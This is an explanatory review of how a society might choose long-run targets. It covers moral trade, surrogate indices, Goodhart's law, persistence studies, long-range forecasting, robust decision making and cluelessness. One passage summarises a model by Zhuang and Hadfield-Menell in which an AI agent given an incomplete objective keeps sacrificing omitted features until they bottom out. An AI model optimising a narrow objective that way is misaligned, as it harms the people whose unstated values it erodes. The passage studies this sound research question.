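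Forethought doubts that people's moral views will converge, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so strange that people avoid learning them, or learn them and don't act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same views. Even two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. This argument depends heavily on only a narrow range of futures being good. If rough agreement were enough, people could leave many of these details unsettled.

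Wealth might make people more altruistic, since a person can use only so much for themselves. The evidence for this is weak so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Many may plan to give more later, though selfish desires without a natural limit would still compete for the money.

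People might also converge for a bad reason. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to trust AI advisers more and more, while a handful of companies decide how much discretion those advisers have and how they use it. If everyone's adviser had the same character, people's views could converge whether or not those views were right.

### Compromise through moral trade

Compromise requires much less agreement, because only a minority has to have the right values and act on them, as long as it can bargain with everyone else. EA Forum's *Moral trade* describes Greg, who cares more about animals than about poverty, and Paul, who has the opposite priorities. If Paul becomes a vegetarian and Greg starts giving to an anti-poverty charity, both think the world has improved.

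In Forethought's larger example, a group with common-sense values trades with a group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and so value each extra galaxy as much as the last. The common-sense group gets the Milky Way, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Suppose there are a million galaxies, each group starts with half of each one, and the common-sense group cares only about the Milky Way. Before the trade, each group has 50% of what it wants. Afterward, the common-sense group has 100% and the utilitarians have 99.9999%.

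The gains are much smaller when both groups value resources linearly and want to use the same resources in different ways. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods. Groups with rival theories of happiness could have the same problem. If each group thinks that only its own favourite experience has value, one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it.

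The two groups can both gain only if some use of resources satisfies both well enough. Let h be the value that each group sees in this "hybrid" use, as a fraction of the value of its own favourite. If each group controls half the resources and spends them on its favourite, each gets 0.5. If they devote everything to the hybrid, each gets h, so the hybrid is better for both when h is above one half. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings who have plenty of both, with an h of perhaps 0.9, but for the two worshippers h may be zero.

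When groups gain little from trade, the result depends on how much each controlled at the start. Forethought guesses that altruists' share of people with linear values is about ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would be about 1% of the people with linear values, who are the ones competing for distant galaxies. Without a good hybrid, altruists might direct only about 1% of those resources.

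Extortion could make bargaining worse than no contact. In the factory-farm example, people who care about animals lose whether they pay or not. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried one out. Carrying out even a small number of threats could ruin the future. Suppose 99% of resources produce one unit of value per unit of resources, and the other 1% go into threats that do 100 units of harm per unit. The net value per unit of resources is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

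Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some drawbacks. It is unsure whether rival groups would accept a legal system that did this, or whether the system would last. A majority could also block good trades by banning what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

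The most important goods for compromise are therefore the ability to make and keep agreements, the ability to gain from trade, protection for minorities and a wide distribution of power. A wide distribution of power matters because a small ruling group may contain nobody with the right values. The distribution of power also affects whether bargains are fair. Otsuka notes that when people bargain from an unequal division of property, past injustice can taint their gains by giving some people more bargaining power. Animals and future generations have no bargaining power, so they benefit from moral trade only if others spend part of their own shares on them.

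## Whether progress on a target means progress on the outcome

People who agree on a target still need evidence that reaching it improves the outcome they care about. A proxy may predict that outcome badly, or it may predict it well until people try to raise the proxy. Economists and medical researchers have studied both problems for outcomes that take years to appear, such as lifetime earnings or survival after a heart attack.

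### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate a policy's long-run effect before the long-run outcomes are known. Suppose a government cuts class sizes and wants to know how many more pupils will finish high school. It runs an experiment in which some pupils get smaller classes, but so far it has only the participants' test scores. It also has older records that show other pupils' scores and whether they graduated, but not their class sizes.

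The researchers first use the older records to work out how to predict graduation from scores, and they call this prediction the surrogate index. They then calculate the index for every pupil in the experiment and compare its average in small and ordinary classes. Suppose each extra point in mathematics predicts a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts a rate 0.6 percentage points higher. If small classes add 5 points in mathematics and 2 in reading, the estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points. The weights come from the older records, so nobody has to decide how much reading matters compared with mathematics.

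The method depends on three conditions:

- pupils in small and ordinary classes were alike to begin with, or researchers can adjust for the differences;
- scores predict graduation in the same way in both sets of pupils;
- the policy affects graduation only through the measured scores.

The last condition, which statisticians call surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. If small classes also teach self-discipline, which helps pupils graduate without raising their scores, the index misses that benefit. Athey and colleagues point out that the two datasets can't show whether surrogacy holds, because neither contains both the policy and the final outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) analyses another danger, hidden common causes. A supportive home might raise both scores and graduation, making higher scores appear to improve graduation more than they do.

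To test the method, Athey and colleagues used a programme from the 1980s that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. Over those nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict this figure from only the early Riverside records, using an index built from data on 13,725 people in three other counties.

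| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's estimate for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

Anyone who assumed after 18 months that the effect would stay the same would have overestimated it by over 80%. The index was almost exactly right, because people in the other counties had shown how much early jobs matter later on. Its estimate of the earnings gain was also close, at $239 a quarter compared with an actual gain of $249.

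This result is impressive, but it is partly due to a favourable setting. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, so part of the outcome was already known. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of surrogacy. Without it, Athey and colleagues could say only that the effect lay between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. They also prove that, for an outcome with no upper or lower limit, the data alone would not rule out an effect of any size.

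Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the method to nine randomised trials of policies such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries. The trials' final results came 5 to 20 years later. The true effect averaged 0.105 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's outcomes vary), and the index underestimated it by about 0.057, so it found slightly less than half of the benefit. The shortfall was greatest for large effects. If a policy's true effect was 0.3 standard deviations, the index would typically predict about 0.09.

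Bernard and colleagues think the main cause is missing proxies: the policies helped people in ways the early surveys didn't record. Their test was otherwise generous, since they built each index from people in the same trial. They also found no sign that the index did better when the early measures better predicted the outcome in ordinary data. This matters for societal goods because people often defend a proxy by citing a strong correlation. Rich countries may be safer and freer than poor ones, but that doesn't show how much safer or freer a particular growth policy would make a country.

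They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but it can also overstate the effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes one such case, in which early success attracts later investment. In the old data, countries that grew rich may have gone on to build hospitals and courts. An index built from those data counts all the benefits of the hospitals and courts as effects of the early growth, so it will overestimate the benefits for a country that grows rich and builds neither.

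Over short periods, the method can work very well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index matched a policy's actual effect on 18-month revenue after one month of data. Choosing policies by their effect on early revenue alone did not detectably beat existing practice. Many organisations use something much simpler than a full index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners in industry also use the term "index" for the short-run effect on one measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. A politician who argues that 1% more growth now makes the future 1% better is likewise using a conversion factor of one, without having estimated it.

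### When the proxy rises and the outcome falls

Leaving out a pathway can make an estimate too small or give it the wrong sign. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known sign of danger. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial about 8% of the patients taking them died within roughly ten months, compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse.

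The same could happen to a society that aims at abundance. Suppose past data show that each extra unit of abundance improves the long-run outcome by 2. A new technology adds one unit of abundance, so the index predicts a gain of 2. But the technology also raises the risk of catastrophe, which nobody measures, and this reduces the value of the outcome by 3. The true effect is 2 − 3 = −1, even though every statistic the government publishes will show progress.

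Adding a good measure of risk to the index would solve the problem in this example, but choosing its weight would require past data on how risk affects the long-run outcome. Such data are hardest to get for the most dangerous risks, since no society has a record of extinctions from which to estimate a weight.

Averaging can produce the paradox even if the policy affects only abundance. Suppose half of all countries spend extra wealth on weapons, so each unit worsens the outcome by 1, while the other half spend it on schools, so each unit improves the outcome by 5. On average, a unit of abundance improves the outcome by 2. A trade policy then gives each country in the first group 3 more units and takes 1 from each country in the second. Average abundance rises by 1, but the average outcome falls by 4, because (3 × −1 + −1 × 5)/2 = −4. To avoid this mistake, analysts must know who receives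 the wealth and what they will do with it, which is what Wiblin asked Cowen about Stalin's Soviet Union.

### Effects over centuries

In 2010, the economist Melissa Dell found that parts of Peru where Spain had forced people to work in mines until 1812 were still poorer than places just outside them. Other studies connect the slave trade with low trust in parts of Africa today. If such results hold up, early institutions can affect societies for hundreds of years.

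Many of these studies may not hold up. The economist Morgan Kelly noticed that they often report unusually strong statistical evidence, while neighbouring places deviate from their predictions in similar ways. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly explains that the studies may be fitting patterns in geography that have nothing to do with history.

If a researcher has data on 100 villages in ten valleys, and all the villages in a valley are alike, the researcher has only ten independent observations. A standard calculation that treats the villages as separate will make the margin of error about 3.2 times too small (the square root of ten). A result that appears to be five standard errors from zero is actually only 1.6 standard errors away and could easily be chance.

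Kelly tested how serious this problem is in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) by generating two meaningless variables, in which nearby places had similar values, and using one to explain the other. Even when the similarity extended over only modest distances, the reported significance was wrong by several orders of magnitude. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three simple checks to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. A 2024 paper by Kelly and Timothy Conley, also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, develops a new regression method to deal with the problem.

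Kelly's criticism is weaker against studies that compare places on either side of a sharp boundary, as Dell's does, and it doesn't show that history leaves no lasting effects. But even a perfect set of such studies would be a biased guide to the future, because researchers look for events whose effects lasted, and many effects don't last. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most Japanese cities the Allies had bombed in the Second World War returned to their earlier rank by size within about two decades. Tracing today's poverty to a decree from 1573 also doesn't show that anyone in 1573 could have predicted it.

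### Forecasts over decades

There is a little direct evidence on how far ahead people can forecast. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that specialists and other well-informed people made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 could not be scored until 2022.

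Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). Everyone's accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

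These results refute the claim that nobody can predict anything 25 years ahead. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A good record over several quiet decades is therefore little evidence that someone can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe.

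A government choosing between targets also has to make a harder kind of prediction. It needs to know how events would differ if it acted differently, whereas a specialist forecasting that Pakistan will test a bomb needs to know where events are heading.

Asking experts to agree on an answer hasn't worked so far. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

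Old forecasts are also hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many were too vague to score and agencies may stop collecting the data needed to check the rest. A government that sets a target for 2075 should therefore define it precisely and pay someone to keep measuring it, so that people then can check whether the theory behind it was right.

### How later events cancel early ones

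Even a correct prediction about the next century may matter little over a thousand centuries. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney models how later events can cancel what people achieve now. If a reform improves the world, a disaster might later undo the improvement, or other people might have made the same improvement later without the reform. From then on, it no longer matters whether the reform succeeded.

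Let p be the amount by which an action raises the probability of the better state, v the extra value that state produces each year, and r the yearly rate of cancelling events. If humanity stays on Earth, the action's expected value is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to T,

where e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the difference by time t, and T is the date when the solar system becomes uninhabitable. If T is distant enough, this is roughly p × v / r.

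If r is 1% a year, a difference has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If r is 0.01% a year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 90%. Halving r does as much good as doubling p, so comparisons of targets should consider how long the effects will last as well as how large they are.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health work would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing human extinction would, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If each later year on Earth contains six billion years of healthy life, the expected gain is 0.00012 years of healthy life for each of those years. At that rate, matching the public health work would take about 83 million years.

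Tarsney also tries less pessimistic figures, setting p at one in ten billion and making each year of the future a hundred times as valuable. The expected gain is then 60 healthy years per year, which needs to last only 167 years. If people settle other stars, even the pessimistic value of p is enough as long as r is below about 0.0135% a year. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, but depends on debatable facts for those who aren't.

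The model gives another reason to treat MacAskill's goods differently from one another. A country that gets rich ten years early will probably lose its lead when others catch up, which is Ord's point about advancements. By contrast, if humanity went extinct, probably little else would produce the result that survival would have, since another intelligent species might take millions of years to evolve. Better institutions could fall anywhere in between. Lock-in would lower r, which would make a good institution far more valuable, but it would preserve a bad one equally well.

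Researchers can't build a surrogate index for a near-best future, because they have only one civilisation to study and its long-run future hasn't happened. Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Researchers can test some early links, such as whether countries with independent courts have fewer civil wars over the following 20 years, but the link from fewer civil wars to a better distant future rests on argument alone.

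### What happens when people aim at a proxy

All these tests concern proxies that people only observe. An intermediate target is a proxy that people also try to change, and this can destroy its connection with the outcome. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noted in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when governments use them for control. He was thinking of measures of the money supply, but others soon applied his observation, now called Goodhart's law, to schools, hospitals and police forces.

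In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways that progress on a target can fail to mean progress on the outcome. The mildest, which they call regressional, occurs because any measurement contains some error, so whoever picks the highest score tends to pick one that error has raised. Suppose a survey of trust measures each country's true level plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the true levels do. Countries that score 10 points above the mean are then, on average, truly only 5 points above it. Choosing such a country as a model is still sensible, but its true level of trust is probably lower than its score.

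In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the normal range fails outside it. Among ordinary democracies, fewer violent protests may indicate that people settle disputes well, but the countries with no protests at all may be the ones where the police arrest anyone who joins one. A government that tried to reach zero would be aiming for a condition it had never studied.

In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. Countries at peace with each other sign many agreements on trade, fishing and tourism. If two hostile governments sign twenty such agreements because an index of coordination counts them, they will improve their scores and remain just as likely to fight.

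Finally, in the adversarial variant, other people learn what the target is and use it for their own purposes. If a defence ministry's budget depends on reducing false alarms, its officials can relabel some of them as "tests". The country then appears safer but has lost its best source of warnings. This failure is the hardest to predict from old data, because nobody had a reason to cheat before the target existed.

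### Targets that leave something out

A target can also do harm when everyone is honest and every measurement is accurate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several features of the world but gives an AI agent an objective that includes only some of them. Because the features compete for limited resources, the agent keeps sacrificing the omitted features for small gains in the included ones, until the omitted features are as low as they can go. They derive conditions under which continuing in this way makes the world worse without limit.

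Suppose a society divides 100 units of effort between abundance and safety, and the value of the result is the product of the two amounts. The society starts with too little abundance and tells its government to increase it.

| Abundance | Safety | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Value rises at first as the target is pursued, peaks when the two are equal, and falls below its starting level only after abundance passes 80. Early success is therefore poor evidence that a society should keep pursuing the target, since it would look the same whether or not the target had left out something vital.

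The result depends on the strong assumptions that every feature matters, the features compete, and the agent pursues its objective relentlessly. Actual goods don't always compete. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, for example, a society has reasons to spend more on safety as it gets richer. Governments also face courts, elections and rival ministries, which usually stop them from sacrificing everything to one number. The result applies best to a powerful actor with a narrow goal and nobody to stop it.

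Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster raised a more general difficulty in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An ideal economy has to meet several conditions at once. They showed that if it can't meet one of them, meeting more of the others may make the economy worse instead of better.

A polluting monopoly is the standard example. Suppose each unit of a chemical costs $20 to make and causes $40 of damage that nobody pays for. The first buyer would pay almost $100, and each further buyer would pay $1 less. A monopolist makes the most profit by selling 40 units. That happens to be the best amount for society, because any further unit would be worth less to its buyer than its full cost of $60. The net benefit is $800. If the government introduces perfect competition but leaves pollution unpriced, the price drops to $20 and sales rise to 80 units, at which point the damage cancels the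 entire benefit. Competition is part of the ideal economy, but introducing it without also pricing pollution leaves society $800 worse off.

Something similar could be true of societal primary goods. Better technology and coordination may be part of every plausible good future, but where one family holds all the power, they can make its rule harder to escape. A society with four of the five goods is therefore not necessarily better placed than a society with three, even if nobody has cheated, chosen a bad indicator or pushed a good too far.

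Lipsey and Lancaster show that partial progress can't generally be presumed to help, though they don't show that it usually does harm. People therefore have to look at how particular goods interact. Some interact only weakly with others. A vaccine against a dangerous virus, for example, will help under most political systems, whereas the value of surveillance depends almost entirely on who controls it.

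### Two cases of gaming

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments paid attention to it because investors and journalists did. India set out to reach the top 50 and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of its reforms were real, but India's score was based on conditions in Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could rise many places in the ranking without changing much for firms elsewhere.

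The people who compiled the index also came under pressure. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate irregularities, reported that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. The Bank was seeking more capital from its members at the time. China would have fallen to 85th place, but it stayed at 78th after staff changed some of the data. The most senior official named in the report disputed its account. The Bank abandoned the index the same day it released the findings.

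Governments that produce their own figures have even more opportunity to change them. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments can't alter. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimates that they exaggerate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, a government whose economy grows by 3% a year would report about 4%, and after 20 years the economy would appear over a fifth larger than it is.

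Light is an imperfect measure of output, but Martínez found the gap even after allowing for many differences between autocratic and other economies, and it was larger where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate. This is worse than random error for anyone who uses growth as a target, because the figures are least reliable in the countries that lack the liberties missing from MacAskill's list. A ranking by growth therefore places those countries too high.

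### How well the remedies work

Using several indicators helps most against random error. In the trust survey example, half of a country's apparent lead was luck. If researchers average four surveys with independent errors, luck accounts for only a fifth of the lead. But surveys often share errors, for instance because people are afraid to criticise the government in any of them. If half of the error is common to all four, luck still accounts for 38% of the lead. Several indicators also make cheating harder, since officials have to falsify them consistently, but they don't help with a danger that none of them measures.

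Setting a threshold instead of maximising keeps a proxy within the range where people have tested it. In the abundance and safety example, a society that stopped at 50 units of abundance would do as well as possible, and one that stopped at 70 would still be better off than when it began. Thresholds therefore protect well against extremal failures and incomplete targets, but less well against gaming, because they make small differences around the cutoff very valuable. Martínez found that autocracies overstated their growth mainly after they had become too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Before that, overstating growth could have lost them access to those loans.

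Revising a target periodically lets people add what they left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who can update the agent's objective while it acts may avoid the worst results. But each revision interrupts the record that would show whether the earlier target worked, and it gives interested parties a chance to influence the new one. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, frequent changes to the methods of *Doing Business* explained most of the movement in Chile's ranking as power passed between left and right. Revision also cannot undo a permanent mistake, so targets that affect who holds power need review before they take effect.

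Independent statisticians are the most direct safeguard against cheating, but a law that declares them independent may not protect them. Andreas Georgiou took charge of Greece's statistical office in 2010 and corrected the 2009 budget deficit to over 15% of GDP. The EU's statistical agency accepted his figures, yet a Greek court later convicted him of breach of duty because he had published them without his board's approval. Measurements that foreigners can make without permission, such as satellite images, are harder to suppress, though they cover only what is visible from outside.

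A society can also keep some measures out of its targets, so that nobody's budget or reputation depends on them. If reported growth rises every year while children's height and the amount of light visible at night stay the same, auditors have reason to check the growth figures. Athey and colleagues similarly held back Riverside's later records to test their predictions. For human extinction there are no later records to hold back, so auditors can check only its warning signs.

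## Choosing targets when probabilities are unknown

Warning signs can show that a danger is growing without showing how likely it is to end in disaster. A society may therefore have to choose between targets without probabilities that everyone accepts. Many analysts then look for a "robust" choice, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures. But "acceptably well" can mean several things, and the choice of target can depend on which meaning people use.

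### What "robust" can mean

Suppose a society can prioritise growth, safety from catastrophe or keeping its options open. Its analysts imagine a calm future in which new technologies are harmless, a mixed one with serious accidents, and a dangerous one in which a single accident could end civilisation. They score how well the society would do under each priority in each future.

| | Calm | Mixed | Dangerous | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
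|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Safety first | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 | 50 | 40 |
| Options first | 75 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 40 | 25 |

Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves in a given future and what the best available choice would have achieved in that future. If the calm future arrives, a society that put safety first gets 60 when it could have had 100, so its regret is 40.

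Safety has the highest average if all three futures count equally. It also has the best worst case, so a society following the "maximin" rule would choose it. A society that wants to minimize its largest regret would instead put options first, because that choice never scores more than 25 points below the best one.

A third approach is to set a standard and look for a choice that meets it in enough futures. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. If the standard is 45 points, safety meets it in all three futures, options in two and growth in one. If the standard is 40 points, options also meets it in all three.

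*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) proposes another rule: stay as far as possible above the worst available choice. Options first is at least 10 points above the worst choice in every future, while growth and safety are each the worst choice in at least one, so this rule also favours options.

Each rule has drawbacks. Maximin considers only the worst case, so it ranks all choices equally if each leaves some possible future in which humanity dies out. Regret depends on which other choices are available. If someone proposed an all-out defence programme that would score 0, 60 and 90, its largest regret would be 100, so nobody following the regret rule would choose it. But adding it would raise the best score in the dangerous future from 50 to 90. This would increase the largest regret for options to 50 and leave the figure for safety at 40, so safety would now beat options.

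These rules also don't use partial knowledge. Options has a higher expected score than safety only if the calm future has a probability above 40%. If the other two futures are equally likely, growth has a higher expected score than options once that probability passes about 44%, so options scores best only between 40% and about 44%, even though it has the smallest maximum regret. People who can't agree on exact probabilities may still agree that the calm future's probability is below 40%, in which case they should put safety ahead of options.

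### The future missing from the list

Suppose the analysts overlooked a future in which an open society lets many small groups experiment with engineered viruses. Growth would score 30 there, safety 80 and options 20. The maximum regret would then be 50 for growth, 40 for safety and 60 for options, so options would go from having the lowest maximum regret to having the highest.

Safety still has the best average and the best worst case, but adding a different omitted future could change that. Suppose the analysts instead add one in which the agency responsible for safety seizes power, where growth scores 50, safety 0 and options 60. Options then has the best average and the best worst case.

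This problem affects decision theory in general. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the theory assumes a decision maker can list every possible state of the world. The list covers "known unknowns" but leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Asking more people for predictions helps to some extent. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, while another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. The collection contained some good predictions, but readers in 1893 had no way to tell which.

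### Looking for the futures that break a plan

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, tell this story to argue for testing plans against a very large number of futures. (This is Steven Popper, not the philosopher Karl.) They worked at RAND, a policy research organisation, and called their method robust decision making. It works roughly as follows:

1. List the actions available now, the uncertain factors that nobody controls, the ways these might interact, and the measures that different people would use to judge the result.
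2. Propose a strategy and simulate it and its rivals in many futures.
3. Search for futures and measures that give the strategy high regret.
4. Change the strategy to deal with those failures, or add a future that someone has just thought of.
5. Repeat until the search finds few serious failures or time runs out.

The strategy usually still fails in some futures, so the analysts work out how likely those futures would have to be for a rival strategy to be the better bet. This is the same kind of calculation as the 40% threshold above. People then only have to judge whether those futures are that likely, rather than estimate the probability of every future.

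The simulation has to produce futures varied enough to expose a bad plan, without having to predict the future. Lempert and colleagues would therefore rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one.

They tried the method on the question of how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. They adapted a simple computer model called Wonderland, which has 43 adjustable inputs and tracks income, population and pollution in rich and poor countries. Pollution above a certain level damages the environment, but people in the model discover that level only by crossing it.

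Lempert and colleagues judged the results by four measures, because people disagree about what counts as success. Two measures combined income and life expectancy, one for rich countries and one for the whole world. The other two added the condition of the environment to each. On all four, a regret of one percentage point is roughly the difference between the twentieth century as it happened and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

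The study began with 16 fixed strategies. Each sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in rich countries, and by one of the same amounts in poor countries. A modest strategy, with one extra point in both, had little regret in almost every future when only income and life expectancy in rich countries counted. When the whole world and the environment counted too, it failed badly wherever the economy grew faster than technology cut pollution per unit of output. A crash programme did well in those futures but was wasteful where the problem would mostly have been solved without it. Every one of the 16 failed badly in a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

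The modest strategy had also done well on all four measures in three scenarios popularized by an environmental research group. A planner who tested it only on those scenarios would have called it robust.

Lempert and colleagues then tried adaptive strategies, which set near-term limits on the growth of emissions and let governments adjust their policies to meet them. These milestones were more robust than any fixed strategy, but a computer search still found futures in which they failed. The next version had ten-year milestones, yearly adjustments and a "safety valve" that relaxed a milestone if meeting it became too expensive. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes the safety valve's purpose in climate policy as making sure that emissions fall without costing too much. The revised strategy did well on all four measures in nearly all the futures, but still failed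 in a few.

The study demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about real milestones. Lempert and colleagues say it can't support policy recommendations, because the model includes few policies and leaves out education and scientific research. The model also assumes that once a society sets a milestone, it changes its policies enough to reach it. Real governments often don't. Wales, for example, has made slow progress towards its target of a million Welsh speakers.

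### Signposts that change the target

An adaptive pathway is a plan that specifies in advance when to change course. James Dewar's method of Assumption-Based Planning, which the US Army has used, provides the main parts. Shaping actions try to bring about a good future, hedging actions limit the damage if a bad one arrives, and signposts are observations that indicate when the mix of actions should change.

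A signpost can also trigger a change of target. For example, a society might put growth first, keep spare vaccine factories as a hedge, and publish a yearly estimate of what it would cost a small group to make a dangerous virus. If the estimate fell below an agreed figure, safety would replace growth as the priority until defences caught up.

In the original table, suppose the society puts options first, later learns which of the three futures it is in, and loses 10 points if it changes its priority. In the calm future it switches to growth and ends up with 90 points. In the other two it gains nothing by switching, so it keeps its scores of 50 and 40. Its largest regret falls from 25 to 10. But in the future with engineered viruses, the regret is still 60 if nobody thought to watch for it.

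The warning also has to come early enough. If a new flood barrier takes 15 years to build, a signpost that gives 10 years' warning comes too late. In the Wonderland model, people learn where the limit is only after they have passed it, which may be tolerable when they can repair the damage. Extinction and lock-in can't be repaired, so their signposts have to show that the event is approaching, and people have to set the trigger low enough to allow for falsely reassuring readings.

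Being adaptable can have drawbacks even when the signposts work. Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders sometimes pretend to be flexible so they can put off hard choices. They also note that refusing to change course can win concessions, as when two drivers speed towards each other and the one who can't swerve wins. If a country reserves the right to abandon a disarmament treaty whenever its own indicators change, its rival has less reason to disarm. Both sides should therefore agree on the indicators and triggers before either needs them.

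### When the sign of the effect is unknown

All these methods assume that people can judge, at least roughly, whether a target makes good futures more likely. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have hardly any idea what most consequences of our acts will be. Cowen's traffic light, which could determine whether another Hitler is born, illustrates this problem.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves answers part of this argument. Greaves accepts that distant effects don't die away and won't cancel out in practice. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each worth one unit and as likely to be good as bad, they will typically leave a net total of about 80 units, good or bad. But decisions depend on expected value. Helping an old woman across the road could lead to a dictator's birth, but we have no reason to think that more likely if we help her than if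 we don't, so these effects cancel in expectation.

Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on giving equal probabilities to possibilities we can't tell apart, a principle that can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a single-coloured book from a shelf, you could give "red" a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. Medical trials also rely on some version of it, so anyone who rejected it completely would have no basis for trusting a doctor's statistics.

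Greaves thinks the serious problem is what she calls complex cluelessness, in which we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. Malaria nets, for example, save children's lives. They also affect the size of the population, which might help or harm later generations, and they might weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

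Andreas Mogensen's example compares a donation for malaria nets with one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put invented numbers on it. The nets are worth 10 to a child and the wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity uses up its resources and 50 if it doesn't. If the donor grants the wish, the probability of using them up is 30%, so the expected value is

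1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

The evidence fits any probability from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets, so the expected value of buying them could be anywhere from 15 to −60. Nets are the better choice only if the probability is below 36%.

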